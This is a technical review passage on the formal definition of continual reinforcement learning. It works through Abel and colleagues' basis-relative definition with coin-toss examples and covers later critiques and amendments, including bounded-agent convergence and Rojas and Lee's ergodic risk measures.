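Abel and colleagues prove that no base agent is optimal in a continual problem. A base agent trivially reaches the basis, so if one were optimal, the problem would not be continual. The converse is false. Suppose two coins have biases of 0.7 and 0.4 that swap once, after 100 tosses, and rewards are discounted. Always tossing the same coin is not optimal, but the problem is still not continual, because the best agent tosses coin 1 a hundred times and then settles on coin 2.

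They also prove that the third row of the table is typical. Unless $\Lambda$ contains only base agents and best agents, the analyst can add all the best agents to the basis. The larger basis still generates $\Lambda$, and the problem is not continual relative to it. Enlarging a basis can never make a non-continual problem continual, because an agent that reaches the smaller basis also reaches the larger one.

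The paper also shows that a smaller set of agents always generates $\Lambda$, because the basis does. The basis must leave out some of the available behaviour, which the paper connects to limits on memory and computation.

No algorithm can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent reaches the basis. For instance, an agent could alternate between two coins until some computer program halts and then settle on one. Predicting whether it settles requires knowing whether the program halts, which no algorithm can determine for every program.

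### Switching tasks and changing labels

The paper's first example has several Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different rewards and transitions. The active process changes with probability 0.001 at each step, and the agent isn't told which one is active. Each process has its own optimal policy. The basis contains every policy that acts at random a fixed 15% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

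Abel and colleagues argue that no base agent can be optimal, because a policy that suits one process is wrong for the next. The argument holds only if processes last long enough for an agent to notice a change and benefit from it, as the example of coins with a swap probability of 1/2 shows. Here a process lasts 1,000 steps on average. In a grid-world simulation with ten processes and 250 runs, Q-learning with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more than Q-learning whose step size shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues call the result unsurprising. The simulation compares two particular algorithms, so it illustrates the definition but doesn't test it.

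In the second example, an agent labels a stream of objects and sees the correct label one step later. It earns 1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, and the distribution of objects and labels changes over time. The basis contains every fixed classifier, meaning every way of assigning one label to each object. The problem is continual if every optimal agent keeps switching classifiers.

Changing labels can have this effect. The paper also mentions shifts towards new objects, but those aren't enough with this basis if each object keeps its label, because some fixed classifier then labels both old and new objects correctly. For such shifts to have this effect, the basis would have to be smaller, for example the classifiers that a small network can represent.

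### When a bounded agent has converged

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines convergence without a basis. Its agents have finitely many memory states, a deterministic update rule and a fixed policy for each state.

The minimal size $c_t$ of an agent's behaviour is the smallest number of memory states that can reproduce everything the agent might do from step $t$ onwards. This number never rises and is at least 1, so it eventually stops falling, and the agent's behaviour has then converged. The agent that tosses each coin ten times before committing needs many states to keep count, but only one after it commits. The stay-or-switch agent needs two states at every step, one for each coin. By this measure it has converged from the start, although relative to the two fixed choices it never stops learning.

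The behaviour of every agent with finite memory converges in this sense, so convergence alone can't distinguish continual learners from other agents. The limiting size is more informative because it measures how much memory the agent's eventual behaviour requires.

The second measure, distortion, concerns performance. It is the largest difference in expected future performance between two visits to the same memory state:

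$$\delta_t = \sup_{h, h'} \left| v(\lambda, e \mid h) - v(\lambda, e \mid hh') \right|,$$

where $h$ has at least $t$ steps and the agent is in the same memory state after $h$ and after $hh'$. An agent that always tosses coin 1 has only one memory state, but in the example with a swap probability of 0.01 its prospects depend on where the two-headed coin is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its expected discounted reward is 8.3 higher after a head than after a tail, out of a possible total of 10, and this gap never shrinks. The stay-or-switch agent has a distortion of zero, because its memory state always matches the last known position of the good coin. The agent with constant behaviour therefore has unstable performance, while the one that keeps switching has stable performance.

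Abel and colleagues show that, in bandits and Markov decision processes, an agent whose behaviour settles exactly also has a limiting distortion of zero. In general environments, either behaviour or performance can settle first.

They acknowledge that exact settling is a strict requirement. In a random environment, Q-learning is unlikely to match one fixed policy in every possible future after any finite time. It is also unclear how an agent with finitely many memory states could keep reducing its step size forever, as the classical convergence theorem for Q-learning requires.

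Reaching a basis is just as strict, because the agent must become exactly equivalent to a base agent. A forecaster that predicts a permanent coin by a running average makes smaller and smaller changes but never becomes exactly equivalent to a constant prediction, so it counts as a continual learner relative to the constant predictions. Abel and colleagues list a variant in which an agent only has to come within some tolerance of a base agent, and others that require it to reach the basis with high probability or on every history.

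### Reaching a basis and learning a target

A basis resembles the learning target of Kumar and colleagues in that the analyst chooses it and the conclusion depends on that choice. Van Roy is an author of both works. But a target is a random variable that carries information. A basis is a set of behaviours, and an agent can settle on a behaviour without learning anything.

For example, the short-sighted agent that, after seeing one tail, takes the safe option forever reaches the basis of fixed choices, even though its regret is permanent. An agent that checks two permanent coins at ever longer intervals never reaches that basis, even though its regret vanishes when the target is the pair of biases.

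The stay-or-switch agent doesn't need to learn anything permanent about how the coins work, since its rule is optimal from the first toss. It keeps finding out where the good coin is now, but that information soon goes out of date.

### Whether the basis is arbitrary

Because the definition depends on a basis, it can classify a problem as continual even when nothing changes and there is nothing to learn. Suppose again that the coins have permanent biases of 0.7 and 0.4. Agent A tosses coin 1 at odd steps and coin 2 at even steps, and agent B does the reverse. Starting with A and switching at every step gives the agent that always tosses coin 1. A and B together generate every deterministic agent, but each earns only 0.55 per toss, so no best agent ever settles on either. The problem is therefore continual by the definition, although one of its best agents tosses the same coin forever and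 ignores every result.

Abel and colleagues prove that for any agent and environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. They number the possible histories and, for any chosen $k$, construct $k+1$ base agents. Each base agent copies the original on a different set of histories, spaced $k+1$ apart, and acts differently on the rest, so for every history one of them copies the original.

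They anticipate the objection that this makes their definition vacuous. In reply, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning must rest on some arbitrary reference object. They also argue that practical constraints narrow the choice, because if a designer is limited to a network of a certain size, the network's possible weights are an obvious basis.

The second reply rules out bases as contrived as A and B, but it can leave more than one reasonable basis. A network that receives only the latest result can't follow the stay-or-switch rule with fixed weights, because it has no record of which coin it tossed, so it would have to keep changing them. A network that also stores its last choice can follow the rule with fixed weights. The same problem is continual for a designer who starts from the first network but not for one who starts from the second, so a claim that a problem is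 continual needs to specify the basis.

Another objection is that an agent can keep switching forever without learning. Abel and colleagues treat the search over a basis as the "behavioral signature" of learning and say only that an agent acts as if it were searching. But if coins with biases of 0.7 and 0.4 change places every 100 tosses on a known timetable, the best agent can follow the timetable without looking at any results. This agent counts as a continual learner because it never settles on a fixed choice, even though it learns nothing in the ordinary sense.

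Abel and others later defined plasticity, a measure of how much information flows from an agent's observations to its later actions. It could separate these cases, since the timetable agent has none, while the stay-or-switch agent responds to every result. Requiring lasting plasticity as well as endless switching would exclude agents that only follow a clock, but the definition would still depend on the basis.

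### Uses and amendments since 2025

Much of the field still describes continual learning in terms of tasks. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as an extension of reinforcement learning in which agents learn, adapt and retain knowledge across many tasks. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopts the formal definition but applies it to a list of $N$ tasks. The definition is a poor fit for a list that ends, because an optimal agent may be able to settle on one policy once the last task has begun and nothing further will change. It applies more naturally if tasks keep arriving or recurring.

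*Position* applies the definition to deployed systems. Its argument covers agents that are too limited to be optimal but still receive rewards after deployment. It excludes cases such as a program that plays checkers, which researchers have already solved. One of its examples is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. The developers deploy a model, collect programmers' responses and update the model every 1.5 to 2 hours. They reported 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

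These figures support frequent updating, but they don't show that the problem is continual in the formal sense, which depends on what the best possible agents do. The definition also gives no reason to update every two hours rather than retrain once a year, so the case for rapid updates has to be based on reward. If the agent includes its retraining procedure, a system that its owners retrain forever can keep switching between weight settings without reaching the basis.

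*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) narrows the setting to one continuing interaction, during which the agent learns, nobody tells it when a task begins or ends, and no reset erases the effects of its actions. It also requires researchers to declare limits on storage, model capacity and computation. These limits would make it easier to agree on a basis, since they restrict which fixed behaviours are available.

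Elelimy and colleagues use the agent's set of policies as the basis and let the learning rule choose among them at random. This allows agents such as Thompson sampling, which a deterministic rule can't produce when the only policies are two fixed choices of coin. They also replace the search for optimal agents with hindsight rationality, and they think the usual assumption that an agent can return to earlier states conflicts with continual learning.

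In *Ergodic Risk Measures*, Rojas and Lee (2025) respond that such ergodicity assumptions neither imply nor rule out a continual problem. Their first example has one state and two actions, and the better action alternates forever. The agent can always return to the state but must keep switching policies. In their second example, the agent starts in one of two states and can never leave it, but the better action within each state keeps changing. Both examples assume a basis of fixed policies that don't depend on time. A policy that depended on the current phase of the alternation would solve the first problem without the agent ever switching policies.

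### Risk that an agent can keep reassessing

Rojas and Lee mainly study continual learning for agents that consider risk as well as average reward. A risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain outcome. One example, conditional value-at-risk, is the average over the worst share $\tau$ of outcomes. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0.45, and another gives 1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise 0. With $\tau = 1$, the second option is better, with a value of 0.7. With $\tau = 0.2$, the first option is better, because the worst fifth of the second option's outcomes are all zeros, which makes its value 0.

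Rojas and Lee propose two requirements for a continual setting. The agent must be able to compute its risk assessment from a finite memory, and new observations or changes in its attitude to risk must keep influencing its behaviour. They argue that two standard kinds of risk measure fail. One is the static measure, which assesses the total outcome at one fixed time. If that time is finite, later observations have no effect, and if it is infinite, the assessment needs unlimited memory.

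A nested measure is time-consistent because it builds each assessment from later ones. This means that if one outcome will be at least as risky as another tomorrow, whatever happens, then it is at least as risky today. Contrary to Rojas and Lee's conclusion, new observations can still change how an agent with such a measure ranks outcomes. Ordinary expected value is time-consistent, yet a single tail lowers the expected value of a coin with a uniformly random bias from above the safe 0.45 to below it. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out nested measures, although computing one with limited memory may still be difficult.

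Their alternative is an ergodic risk measure. The agent can compute it closely enough at each step from a finite stretch of recent history, and the measure doesn't have to be time-consistent. One example is the long-run average of the conditional value-at-risk of each reward, provided the effect of the starting point fades.

They test this objective on a task with two states, red and blue, where the agent chooses which to occupy. In one version, the agent's attitude changes from risk-neutral to risk-averse, and over 50 runs it learned to prefer blue and then switched to red, as intended. In the other, the reward distributions change, and over 10 runs the agent kept finding the state with the better risk value. These simulations show that a learner can follow such changes when choosing between two states, but they don't compare the objective with nested measures.
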